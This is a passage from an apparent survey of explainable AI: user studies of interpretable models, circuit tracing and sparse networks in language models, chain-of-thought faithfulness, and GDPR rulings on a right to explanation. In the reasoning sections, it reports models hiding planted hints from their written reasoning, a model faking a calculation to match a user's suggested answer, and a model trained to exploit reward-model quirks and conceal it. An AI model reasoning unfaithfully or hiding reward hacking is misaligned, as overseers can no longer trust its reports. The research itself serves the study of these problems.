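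In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict for each of 12 apartments, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. The second experiment repeated this with prices divided by ten, in case New York prices had confused people. The next table gives effect sizes in standard deviations, calculated from the published test statistics.

| Comparison | New York prices | Prices divided by ten |
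|---|---|---|
| Error in guessing the model's prediction: clear two-feature model against the other three | 0.88 lower | 0.98 lower |
| Error in guessing the model's prediction: clear eight-feature model against the other three | 0.58 higher | 0.68 higher |
| Distance from the model's ordinary predictions: clear two-feature against black-box eight-feature | 0.06, not significant | 0.06, not significant |
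| Distance from a badly wrong prediction: clear against black-box | 0.19 lower | 0.34 lower |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people could predict a linear regression much more easily when they saw its two weights, but that showing eight weights made the model harder to predict than in any other condition, including the one that hid all eight. They noticed this only when they went back over the data, but it happened in both experiments. Most taxonomies count a linear regression as a white box whether it has two features or eight.

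Predicting the model's estimates more accurately did not make people follow them more closely on ordinary apartments. Following them more closely would have helped, because people's own adjustments made the estimates worse on average. People with any version of the model still did better than a group with no model.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether people would catch a large mistake by using an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Both versions of the model overpriced it at about $1.5 million because they added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. Participants in every condition gave estimates that were too high, but those who could see the weights corrected the model's price less, even though the weights showed the cause of the mistake. The published variance tables imply a gap of about $37,000 in the first experiment and about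 $7,000 in the second, where the model's price was roughly $150,000. These differences are modest, but they run against the expectation that transparency helps people notice errors. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, seeing the weights made no significant difference to how far participants departed from the model's price.

In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they knew there was a model and then revised their estimates. The disadvantage of the clear models disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the displayed weights had distracted people from the apartment itself, and that estimating first had made them look at it properly. They tested this in the fourth experiment by warning some participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the weights were again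 more easily misled, by about 0.36 standard deviations on two unusual apartments. With the warning, the clear and black-box conditions did not differ significantly.

These experiments involved laypeople, one kind of model and one housing market, and a professional valuer might well have noticed the bathrooms. The researchers also used the model's weights to work out which apartments it would overprice. A clear model thus helped people looking for faults in the model as a whole, but slightly hindered people judging one apartment.

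### Longer rules and harder questions

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, studied decision sets, collections of if-then rules that a reader scans for the one that applies. They recruited 900 people and analysed responses from the 367 who passed the practice questions and did not stall on a question. The rules described which meals or medicines suited imaginary aliens, so participants could not rely on prior knowledge.

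Lage and colleagues varied the number of rules, their length, the number of newly defined concepts and how often conditions were repeated. Each new concept added about six seconds to the time people took to answer correctly, and each extra line added about one second. None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. This may be because the researchers told participants to put accuracy before speed and had already used practice questions to screen out those who found the task hardest. A test that recorded only right and wrong answers would have missed the extra effort, which could matter to a loan officer with 50 applications to check in a day.

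The type of question affected accuracy much more than the complexity of the rules did. In some questions, people had to work out a recommendation, and in others they had to judge whether an alien's satisfaction with a recommendation would change if one fact changed. In the experiments on the size of the rule set, the odds of a correct answer on the second type were about a quarter of those on the first for medicines, and under a fifth for meals, even though a guess on the second type had a 50% chance of being right.

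Slack and colleagues had found no such gap with trees, where people were right about the original and changed inputs equally often. But the questions in the two experiments differed in difficulty. Lage and colleagues always chose a change that made a different rule apply, so people had to search the list again. In Slack and colleagues' experiment, half of the changes left the answer the same, and many of these may also have left most of the path through the tree unchanged.

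### Trees and weights as explanations of a network

A tree or a list of weights can also serve as a surrogate for a black box. In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) trained small neural networks to classify mushrooms and wines from six features each, then gave 340 people global explanations of one of them. Some saw a decision tree, some the weights of a linear model, and others a mixture. Each surrogate agreed with its network on 90% of the cases people saw. Participants predicted the network's output for 40 cases and tried to reverse it for another 40 by changing one feature. They could see the explanation in some trials and had to remember it in others.

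The next table gives the comparisons in which the two kinds of explanation differed significantly.

| Task | Tree | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the mushroom network, explanation visible | 78.7% | 65.6% |
| Predict the wine network, from memory | 63.9% | 72.3% |
| Reverse the wine network's output | 26.8% | 43.6% |

Only the mushroom result resembles the older finding that trees are easiest. Rawshan and colleagues suggest that the weights suited the wine data better because wine quality depended more linearly on the features. The tree was also harder to remember. Accuracy on wine fell from 74.8% with the tree on screen to 63.9% without it, while people who had learned the weights did about as well from memory. Slack and colleagues did not test memory, because their participants always had the model in front of them.

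The poor results for reversing an output may be partly due to the surrogates. A person can read a threshold off the tree and move the wine's alcohol content just past it without changing the network's answer, because the network's answer changes at a different point. Rawshan and colleagues found that simulated users succeeded more often if they overshot the threshold. A loan applicant who made only the minimum change indicated by a surrogate could still be refused for the same reason.

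They found no significant effect from more complex explanations, but they compared only trees of depth two and three, and linear models with three and six weights. They also excluded 300 people who failed a comprehension test on the displays. The percentages therefore cover only people who could already read the explanations, and the general public would probably do worse.

### Learning about a model from single decisions

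In other experiments, people see explanations of individual decisions and have to work out the model's general behaviour from them. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people graphs of values changing over time, which a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. Highlights marked the part of each graph that the AI had supposedly used. Participants predicted the class of 20 graphs and learned the right answer after each, then predicted 20 more without feedback.

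Baer and colleagues had built the AI's rule themselves, so they knew which part of each graph mattered. They gave different groups highlights that overlapped that part by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. People predicted less accurately at 70% than at 100%, but no worse at 55% than at 70%, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Improving a method's measured faithfulness may therefore make no difference to its users.

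Even with perfect highlights, only some participants predicted well above chance. Highlights show people where to look but not which pattern separates the classes, so participants still had to work out the rule. Some predicted the AI's decisions accurately, at least on graphs like these, but described the wrong pattern when asked what it had used, so they could not have told an auditor what its policy was.

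Irrelevant highlights can make people worse at predicting a classifier than no highlights. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) tested this with 1,150 people who were learning to predict an image classifier's decisions. During training, one group saw explanations, another saw only the images, and a third saw highlights unrelated to the classifier, on the parts of an image that naturally catch the eye. The third group made worse predictions than the group that saw only the images.

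Explanations in words have a similar limit. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) gave people a language model's answer to one question, with or without the model's explanation, and asked them to predict its answer to a follow-up question. The explanation helped when it stated a criterion that came up again in the follow-up and that the model applied there. It helped less when the follow-up changed a condition that the explanation did not mention. When the follow-up was nearly the same question, many people predicted correctly without an explanation because they assumed the model would repeat its answer. An experiment that used only such questions would overstate how well people understand the model.

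### Comparisons on the same task

The most direct evidence about local and global explanations comes from experiments that add global explanations to local ones and test whether people do better. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found mixed results. In some studies, the global explanations improved people's understanding and kept them from trusting the model too much, while in others they added to the workload without improving performance. The survey links the benefits to tasks such as predicting whether an offender will commit another crime, where people wanted to know how each variable affected the result. It found no benefit in tasks where people could check a prediction by reading the text it was based on. This pattern is plausible, but it comes from comparing studies that also differed in other ways.

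In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people four charts that explained single predictions (local) and three that explained whole models (global), with and without a description written by a language model. The descriptions raised agreement with "I understand how the model works" from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, by about the same amount for local and global charts. The average rating was 3.87 for the local charts and 3.67 for the global ones, but every chart came from a different task, so this does not show that local explanations are easier to understand.

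The ratings may also overstate what people had learned. Participants were about as willing to say that they understood the model after a local chart, which gives the reasons for one prediction, as after a global chart. Truss and colleagues did not test whether participants could predict anything. Baer and colleagues compared people's ratings of their own understanding with their accuracy and found that the two matched only when the highlights were completely correct. In practice, users rarely know whether an explanation is correct, so they can't tell when to trust their sense that they understand it.

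*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), which compared white-box and black-box assistance in sleep medicine, has the same weakness. Specialists used both kinds of AI to find brief awakenings in sleep recordings. Their average confidence was 9.1 with the white box and 7.8 with the black box, and they also found the white box's predictions easier to validate (8.8 against 7.8). One participant said that the white box made the work much faster because they could rely on the AI to have marked everything important. This participant was 1.5 times faster with it when the AI helped from the start, but took about twice as long when using it for quality control. The remark also recalls the apartment experiments, since someone who relies on the AI in this way is unlikely to notice what it has missed.

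### How well the labels predict these abilities

People can perform very differently with models that are all called "white box", even models from the same family, so the label does not describe a single human ability. *On the interpretability of part-prototype based classifiers* compares five image classifiers that explain their decisions by matching parts of a picture to stored examples called prototypes, a design that researchers usually present as interpretable. Participants correctly predicted 96% of one classifier's decisions, between 85% and 93% for three others, and only 49% for the fifth, ProtoPool. A ProtoPool prototype can belong to several classes, so people could not tell from the matching prototype which class the model would choose.

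The label is most reliable as a guide to whether people can work through a single decision of a small model. In Slack and colleagues' experiment, people did this clearly better with the tree than with the network. The label is less reliable as a guide to whether people can predict a model's other outputs, because the number of features, the type of data and people's memory can reverse the ranking of the models. The apartment experiments don't support the idea that a white box helps people catch mistakes, and on the strangest apartments people did slightly better with the black box.

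People can also have one of these abilities without the others. The participants who best predicted the apartment model were no better at correcting it, and some of Baer and colleagues' participants predicted the AI's decisions without knowing its rule. Even if a lender's staff can all read its decision tree, they may therefore fail to catch wrong refusals. To find out, the lender would have to give them some applications that the tree gets wrong and count how many they notice.

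## Studies of single outputs and whole networks in language models

A lender can print its decision tree for its staff to read. The developers of a large language model can also inspect every number in it, so it is a white box to them in the sense of access, but they can learn very little about how it works from the numbers alone. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) lists DeepSeek-R1, a model with published weights, at 671 billion parameters. A person reading one per second would need over 21,000 years to finish, and would still not know why the model gave a particular answer.

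A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token is a separate output that depends on the prompt and on everything written so far, so an answer of 200 tokens involves 200 decisions. Some researchers explain the choice of one token, and others treat the whole answer as a single decision.

### Features and circuits

Nearly all language models are *transformers*, networks with two main kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between token positions. MLP layers process the information at each position, using many small units called neurons.

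Neurons are poor units of explanation because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A common theory is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. Researchers train a second network to express the first network's activity as *features*, which are usually inactive and often respond to something recognisable, such as the word "digital" or a harmful request. A *circuit* is a group of connected features or neurons that produces some behaviour.

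*Mechanistic interpretability* is the search for features and circuits. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda criticised earlier methods for producing circuits too large to study or failing to separate a network's local and global behaviour.

### How circuit tracing works

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe a method developed at Anthropic for explaining why a model produced one particular token. They used it on a small 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The steps are as follows:

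1. Train a more readable substitute for the MLP layers. This substitute, a *cross-layer transcoder*, learns to reproduce the layers' outputs with features. The largest one for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at any token.
2. Run the original model on one prompt and hold its attention patterns fixed. Wherever the substitute's result differs from the original's, add an error term that makes up the difference.
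3. Calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output. The contribution is A = a · w, where a is the feature's activity and w is the strength of its connection to the target on this prompt. The results form an *attribution graph*.
4. Prune the graph, which can have millions of connections. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the features and other nodes, and about 20% of the behaviour the graph explains. People then label what remains and group similar features.
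5. Suppress or strengthen a group of features in the original model, and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

After step 2, the substitute's output always matches the original's, but only because the error terms correct any difference. Without these terms, the substitute for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original in half of the test cases. The test cases excluded the tokens that were easiest to predict. The evidence that a graph is right therefore comes mainly from step 5.

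Like LIME, the method describes a complicated model using sums that hold near one input. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to approximating a curve by its tangent, which is accurate at one point but diverges elsewhere. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to models that also take images, again with a separate graph for each prompt.

### Dallas, Texas and Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it completed the sentence with "Austin". The model could have memorised a similar sentence, or worked out the state first and then the capital.

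The graph showed both. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". There were also direct connections from Dallas to "Austin", which bypassed Texas. Lindsey and colleagues then intervened in Haiku itself:

| Change to the model | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress the Dallas features | Texas features weaken, and the model names other state capitals |
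| Suppress the features for the word "capital" | features for naming a capital weaken, but Texas features barely change |
| Suppress the features for naming a capital | the model gives a completion that is not a capital |
| Replace the Texas features with California features | the model answers "Sacramento" |

This is good evidence that the intermediate step was real. It also supports the weak dependence claim, that understanding a decision requires some general knowledge of the model, because the explanation covers other states as well as Texas. But the graph for "Austin" alone could not establish this. Lindsey and colleagues found the California features by tracing a second prompt, about Oakland, and had to intervene to show that the Texas and California features were interchangeable.

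### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is their own impression of prompts they chose, not a measured success rate. They add that the examples they published are successful cases, and even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

One reason is that an error term influences later features but has no inputs in the graph, so nobody can trace it back further. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for malware in scrambled spelling, it refused. Almost everything in the graph at the scrambled words was an error term, and they could not find out what had triggered the refusal.

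The fixed attention patterns leave another gap in the graph. When the model was asked whether the Second World War ended in (A) 1776, (B) 1945 or (C) 1865, it answered "B". The graph linked this answer to the letter beside the correct date, but did not show what had identified 1945 as correct. In July 2025, Anthropic's interpretability researchers added a way to trace attention, according to the Transformer Circuits Thread, where they publish their work.

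The graphs also vary in how well they predict the effects of interventions. In one test by Ameisen and colleagues, the influence of one feature on another in the graph correlated at 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the real model. Predictions were reasonably good one layer after an intervention, but errors built up over later layers. In a replication, the AI company Goodfire confirmed that transcoders can find interesting structure, but saw hints that they may break up a computation differently from the original model.

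Even a perfect graph for one prompt would not describe the model, because the active features, attention patterns and error terms all change with the prompt. It can also be hard to tell whether two graphs show the same mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but every feature they checked was active on only some. A person would therefore have to decide which features to treat as equivalent.

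### Connections that hold across prompts

Ameisen and colleagues also looked for connections that do not depend on the prompt. Part of one feature's influence on another comes from a fixed weight, V, calculated from the transcoder. A complete table of these weights might have served as a wiring diagram of the substitute model, though not necessarily of the original model.

The main obstacle was *interference*. Millions of features pass information through the same limited set of channels, so features can have a large weight between them even if they are never active together. For a feature that promotes names of games, many of the largest weights led to features with no clear connection to games. To filter these out, Ameisen and colleagues adjusted each weight:

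V′ = V · E[aₛ · aₜ] / E[aₜ]

Here aₛ and aₜ are the activities of the source and target features, and E is an average over many prompts. If V is 10 but the two features are never active together, V′ is 0. If V is 2 and the source's activity is 3 whenever the target is active, V′ is 6.

The adjustment made the game feature's connections much easier to interpret, but it can also remove real connections. When one feature always keeps another switched off, the two are never active together, so V′ is 0. Such connections matter in Haiku, where features for familiar names suppress features that would otherwise lead the model to say it cannot answer. The adjusted weights also depend on which prompts go into the average, and they leave out influence that passes through attention.

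The approach worked better on a narrow subject, the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. For 36 + 59, one path in Haiku computes the final digit, 5, from 6 and 9, while another estimates the total. Together they give 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the answer became 98, with the right tens digit but the wrong last digit. Across all the sums, most of the connections made sense. For example, features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" both feed features for numbers ending in 5.

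This is a general account of an ability, and the graph for one sum had suggested it. But Ameisen and colleagues could confirm what each feature did only because they could test it on every sum, as an auditor can test all eight kinds of applicant in the lending example. When they looked only at ordinary text, they mistook a "6 + 9" feature for one that represents any sum ending in 5. The same exhaustive test isn't possible for poems or harmful requests, because nobody can list them all. Even for these sums, the smaller 18-layer model had 2,931 prominent features.

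Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a feature's connections to later features help predict whether adjusting that feature will change the model's behaviour, but describes its results as preliminary.

### Networks trained to have readable circuits

Researchers can train a network to be easier to interpret instead of studying an ordinary one. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They forced most of a network's weights to be zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

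Researchers trained language models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a program. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping its performance at a set level. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted code equally well.

One task was to close quoted text with the same mark that opened it, single or double. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention layer uses the first neuron to locate the mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. Gao and colleagues confirmed that the small circuits could perform the tasks without the rest of the network,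 and that removing them severely damaged performance.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal that marks opening brackets across the preceding text. Gao and colleagues realised that a very long list would dilute this average, and correctly predicted that the model would then close a nested list with one bracket too few. Long lists caused the same error in ordinary networks of similar ability. Someone who had only explained correct answers on short lists would have had little reason to suspect this fault.

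Each of these circuits covers every example of a task, so it explains more than a single output, but it does not describe the whole model. The four main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses only nine of them. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits because they looked simple and interpreted them by hand. Each circuit took a researcher roughly a day.

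Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters, less than a thousandth of the size of DeepSeek-R1. They conclude that the method cannot be used to fully interpret the most capable models.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tries to explain a network weight by weight instead of task by task. This could bring researchers closer to an account of the whole model, since one weight may take part in many circuits. The paper finds that people can individually explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models, but not in ordinary models.

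### Proofs based on a mechanism

Researchers who understand how a network works should be able to prove something about its behaviour without trying every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using tiny transformers that read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. The dimensions they give work out to 8,320 parameters per transformer.

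The network gives larger numbers more attention, then copies each number in proportion to the attention it gets. On average, a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number that is smaller by one. If the input is 40, 40, 40, 41, the 41 gets 3.4/(3 + 3.4), or about 53%, of the attention, which is more than the three 40s combined.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 of these networks and wrote proofs that used different amounts of this understanding. Each proof guarantees a minimum accuracy for a network. The next table gives averages for three of the approaches.

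| Approach | Calculations needed | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | about 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Split the network into parts and check each one | about 34 million | 95.31% |
| Use more of the mechanism | about 2 million | 70.2% |

If a network has 16.8 million possible inputs, testing it on all of them shows every decision it can make. This gives its exact accuracy and requires no understanding of its mechanism. The same test is impossible for a language model, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ different prompts of just ten tokens.

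The shorter proofs give weaker guarantees because the mechanism does not account for everything in the network. The unexplained remainder looks like noise and does little harm in practice, but a proof has to allow for the worst way its errors could combine. Gross and colleagues identify the build-up of these errors as a key obstacle, and it would presumably be worse in a network with many layers. An average guarantee also does not show which inputs the network gets wrong, so a guarantee of 95% is little help in judging any one decision.

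*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) cites two follow-up studies. It recommends using such proofs to test explanations found by other methods, since a more faithful explanation should allow a shorter proof with a stronger guarantee.

### A model's written reasoning

Many language models write out a *chain of thought*, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. Reading these steps takes no special tools, but they explain that one answer only if they reflect what produced it.

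To test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer, researchers often plant a hint. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that favours a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes it is B. If the model switches to B, the hint almost certainly made the difference, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning acknowledges it. According to Young, Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

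Young repeated the test in 2026 on 12 models with published weights. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. Individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, with no strong relationship to size. The type of hint also mattered:

| Hint | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| An expert believes this answer | 53.9% |
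| Data attached to the question lists this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without authorisation | 79.4% |

Young's acknowledgement rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost twice Chen and colleagues' figure. The difference does not show that the model's reasoning had become more faithful, because Young's hints were more explicit, the criterion for acknowledging a hint was broader, and the model may have been updated. Judging Young's responses by a different method raised the overall rate to 82.6% and the rate for the expert-opinion hint to 97.3%, which moved that hint from second lowest of the five to highest. These percentages depend too much on the test to serve as a general score for how far to trust a model's reasoning.

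In a rough keyword count, references to the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers, so someone who reads only the answer will usually miss the hint's influence. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary test questions without planted hints, including in models trained to reason at length, though these were generally more faithful.

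Circuit tracing can sometimes reveal computation that a model's written steps leave out. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that a person had worked out the answer as 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8. Circuit tracing showed that it had got this number by working backwards, dividing 4 by 5. On an easier problem, which needed the square root of 0.64, the tracing showed a real calculation, and Haiku reached the same result whatever answer the person suggested.

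A chain of thought can also be hard to interpret without being false, because readers cannot tell which steps mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measure the importance of a step by its *advantage*:

advantage = P(same answer | the text up to and including the step) − P(same answer | the text before the step)

They estimate each probability by having the model finish its answer 50 times from that point. In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error. The first remark left the probability unchanged, while the second led the model to correct a sign and raised the probability from about 52% to 94%. Other language models that read the reasoning identified the important steps better than a simple baseline did, but far from perfectly. Training a model for the task helped much more with wrong answers than with right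 ones.

Often no single reasoning step matters much. In 61% of its responses with reasoning mode on, the smallest model that Du and colleagues tested was more likely than not, at every step, to go on to reach the correct answer. This means that the model would usually have succeeded with different steps. It may still have needed to reason, because each of the 50 continuations could include more reasoning. Important steps were more common on harder problems, which fits the conclusion of *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) that difficulty affects whether written reasoning influences the answer.

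A correct answer does not guarantee faithful reasoning. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (November 2026) reported no consistent relationship between faithfulness and correctness across models and datasets. However, models tended to be less certain of answers that were less faithful to their reasoning, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.80.

### Whether single explanations add up

Explaining single outputs has taught researchers how some narrow parts of language models work in general, such as how Haiku adds two numbers, but they also had to test each explanation on many other inputs. In one example, Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to score well on the automatic scoring system used in its training, including by exploiting the system's known quirks, and to hide that it was doing so. They found a feature representing these quirks that was active in all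 100 short conversations they tried, but in only one of 100 when they removed the conversational format.

They then traced particular outputs. One quirk was a preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Suppressing the quirk features reduced the probability of such a verse from about 48% to 12%. Another quirk was recommending chocolate as an ingredient for soup, but most of the influence on that output came through routes other than the quirk features. The feature reflected something true of the model in every conversation but did not fully explain each output. The researchers also knew in advance that the model had a hidden goal.

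In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested newer tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B misstated what a short piece of code does in 26 of 30 attempts. When they renamed the code's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only one of 30. They collected many such edits and asked an AI system to predict which of them changed a model's behaviour.

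The AI system did no better with any of three tools that read a model's internal activity than with the conversation alone. One was the *natural language autoencoder*, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* to describe activity in ordinary words. Its descriptions usually mentioned both the edited detail and the behaviour, but stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that made a difference. Karvonen and colleagues did not test attribution graphs or let the AI system intervene in the models, so the result is not direct evidence against circuit tracing. But it shows that a readable description of a model's internal activity may not help anyone answer what-if questions about the model.

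Researchers disagree about whether full understanding is a realistic aim. Gao and colleagues ultimately aim for it, but accept that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott call mechanistic interpretability a "misguided quest" in the title of a 2025 article, which is cited in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026). In a joint review on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features and circuits, Jack Lindsey, Neel Nanda and Tom McGrath compare the study of AI models to biology rather than engineering, because nobody designed the mechanisms. Biologists know a great deal about cells without fully understanding any organism, so on this view partial knowledge can be worth having.

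Gao and colleagues suggest one less ambitious goal: thoroughly understanding a narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception. Anyone who relied on this to approve a model would need to know how much the method could miss. Lindsey and colleagues write that finding nothing wrong with a model using their present methods would be only slight evidence that it was safe.

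## Court rulings and laws on explaining automated decisions

Companies use models that nobody can fully explain to make decisions about people, so legislators and judges have had to determine what a company owes to someone it turns down this way. In the European Union, the main law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. A company may make such decisions if, for example, it needs them for a contract, but the person affected can then demand human intervention, give her view and contest the decision. Under Article 15, she can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this meant the logic of the system or the reasons for her own result.

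### The dispute over a right to explanation

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, argued in 2017 that the GDPR guaranteed less explanation than people claimed. They distinguished explanations of *system functionality*, such as the criteria and types of data that a credit-scoring system uses, from explanations of *specific decisions*, such as how the system weighted one applicant's data to reach her score. They also distinguished explanations that a company gives before a decision from those it gives afterwards. Before the decision, they wrote, a company can explain only how the system functions, because nobody can know the reasons for a decision that has not been made.

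They made an exception for simple models that a company has fully disclosed. Someone who has read the lending model's table in the earlier example can work out, before applying, whether the lender will refuse her and why. The distinction between individual decisions and the whole model matters much more when the model is too large for anyone to understand as a whole.

They argued that the GDPR mentions an explanation of the decision only in recital 71, which is part of its non-binding preamble, and not in Article 22's binding list of safeguards. An earlier draft of the list had included one, so they inferred that the legislators had dropped it on purpose. They accepted that Article 15 lets people learn how a system functions, which they called a limited "right to be informed".

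Selbst and Powles (2017) replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* that the right is real, even though no single provision has that name, because Articles 13 to 15 entitle people to meaningful information. They thought this information should at least enable people to exercise their other rights.

Edwards and Veale (2017), in *Slave to the Algorithm?*, instead divided explanations into *model-centric* and *subject-centric* ones. According to a review in the online law journal Jotwell, model-centric explanations disclose information such as the type of model, its input data, its performance and how its developers tested it. Subject-centric explanations describe the region of the model around one person's record. The campaign organisation Open Rights Group, in *Machine learning and the right to explanation in GDPR*, matched these to explanations of systems and of decisions,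 but the match is rough. An auditor could know a model's type, accuracy and test results without knowing how it treats old defaults, so a model-centric explanation may not provide model-level transparency. A subject-centric explanation covers both the applicant and people similar to her.

Edwards and Veale feared that the search for a right to explanation would be a distraction at best, and at worst could encourage a "transparency fallacy", in which people receive information but are no better protected. They saw promise in explanations built by observing a model from outside, because companies worried about trade secrets might object less to these.

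### A refused phone contract

The main ruling on the dispute is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator refused to conclude or extend a €10-a-month contract with a customer, identified as CK in the judgment. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B) had found her not creditworthy enough.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. D&B challenged the order in court. It had already told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" in her score, and it argued that a trade secret excused it from telling her more. In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that this information was not enough for her to understand how D&B had arrived at the score.

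That ruling was final, but D&B provided nothing more. The City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that D&B had done enough, so CK went to court again. The Administrative Court in Vienna now had to specify what D&B must hand over. It appointed an expert, who listed the following as a minimum:

- the personal data that D&B had used, such as date of birth, address and sex
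- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that CK received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted D&B to list the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after CK's score, so that CK could check whether the explanation was true. The Vienna court had reason to want a check, because the information D&B had given CK, including a score, showed that she had very good credit, but the actual assessment had classed her as unable to pay €10 a month.

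In February 2022, the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what "meaningful information" has to contain. It also asked whether the information must allow the person to check its accuracy, and what should happen if it includes trade secrets or other people's data.

The Court of Justice suspended the case until it had decided *SCHUFA Holding*, another case about credit scores, in December 2023. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that the ruling treats automated credit scoring as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score when it accepts or refuses a customer. Otherwise, D&B could have said that it had not refused CK anything, while the phone operator could have said that D&B had calculated the score. A single output of a model can therefore be the "decision" in law, even if a different company acts on it.

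### What the Court required

The Court began with the wording of Article 15. The word for "meaningful" is closer to "useful" or "relevant" in some EU languages and to "important" in others, and in English and German it can also suggest that the information is easy to understand. The Court treated these meanings as complementary. For "logic", the Czech version uses a word for procedure and the Polish version a word for principles. The Court concluded that the phrase covers all relevant information about the procedure and principles by which a company uses personal data to reach a particular result.

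The Court then considered the purpose of the right. People are entitled to contest an automated decision, but they cannot do so effectively unless they understand the reasons for it. The Court therefore held that Article 15 gives them "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of its result.

A company cannot meet this duty just by sending the person a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The formula on the expert's list would therefore not have been enough by itself. A complex system does not exempt a company from the duty. The Court objected to complex formulas, so a simple one may be acceptable. Most applicants could follow the lender's formula, "approve if I + G is at least 1", once told what the letters stood for.

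D&B must also let CK understand which of her personal data it used. The Court added that the Vienna court could find it sufficiently transparent to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result. Such an explanation resembles the counterfactual explanations that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed in 2017.

Without this extra information, a list of the data used could mislead the refused applicant in the lending example. If the lender listed past defaults, which its model receives but ignores, she might spend months trying to clear her record for nothing.

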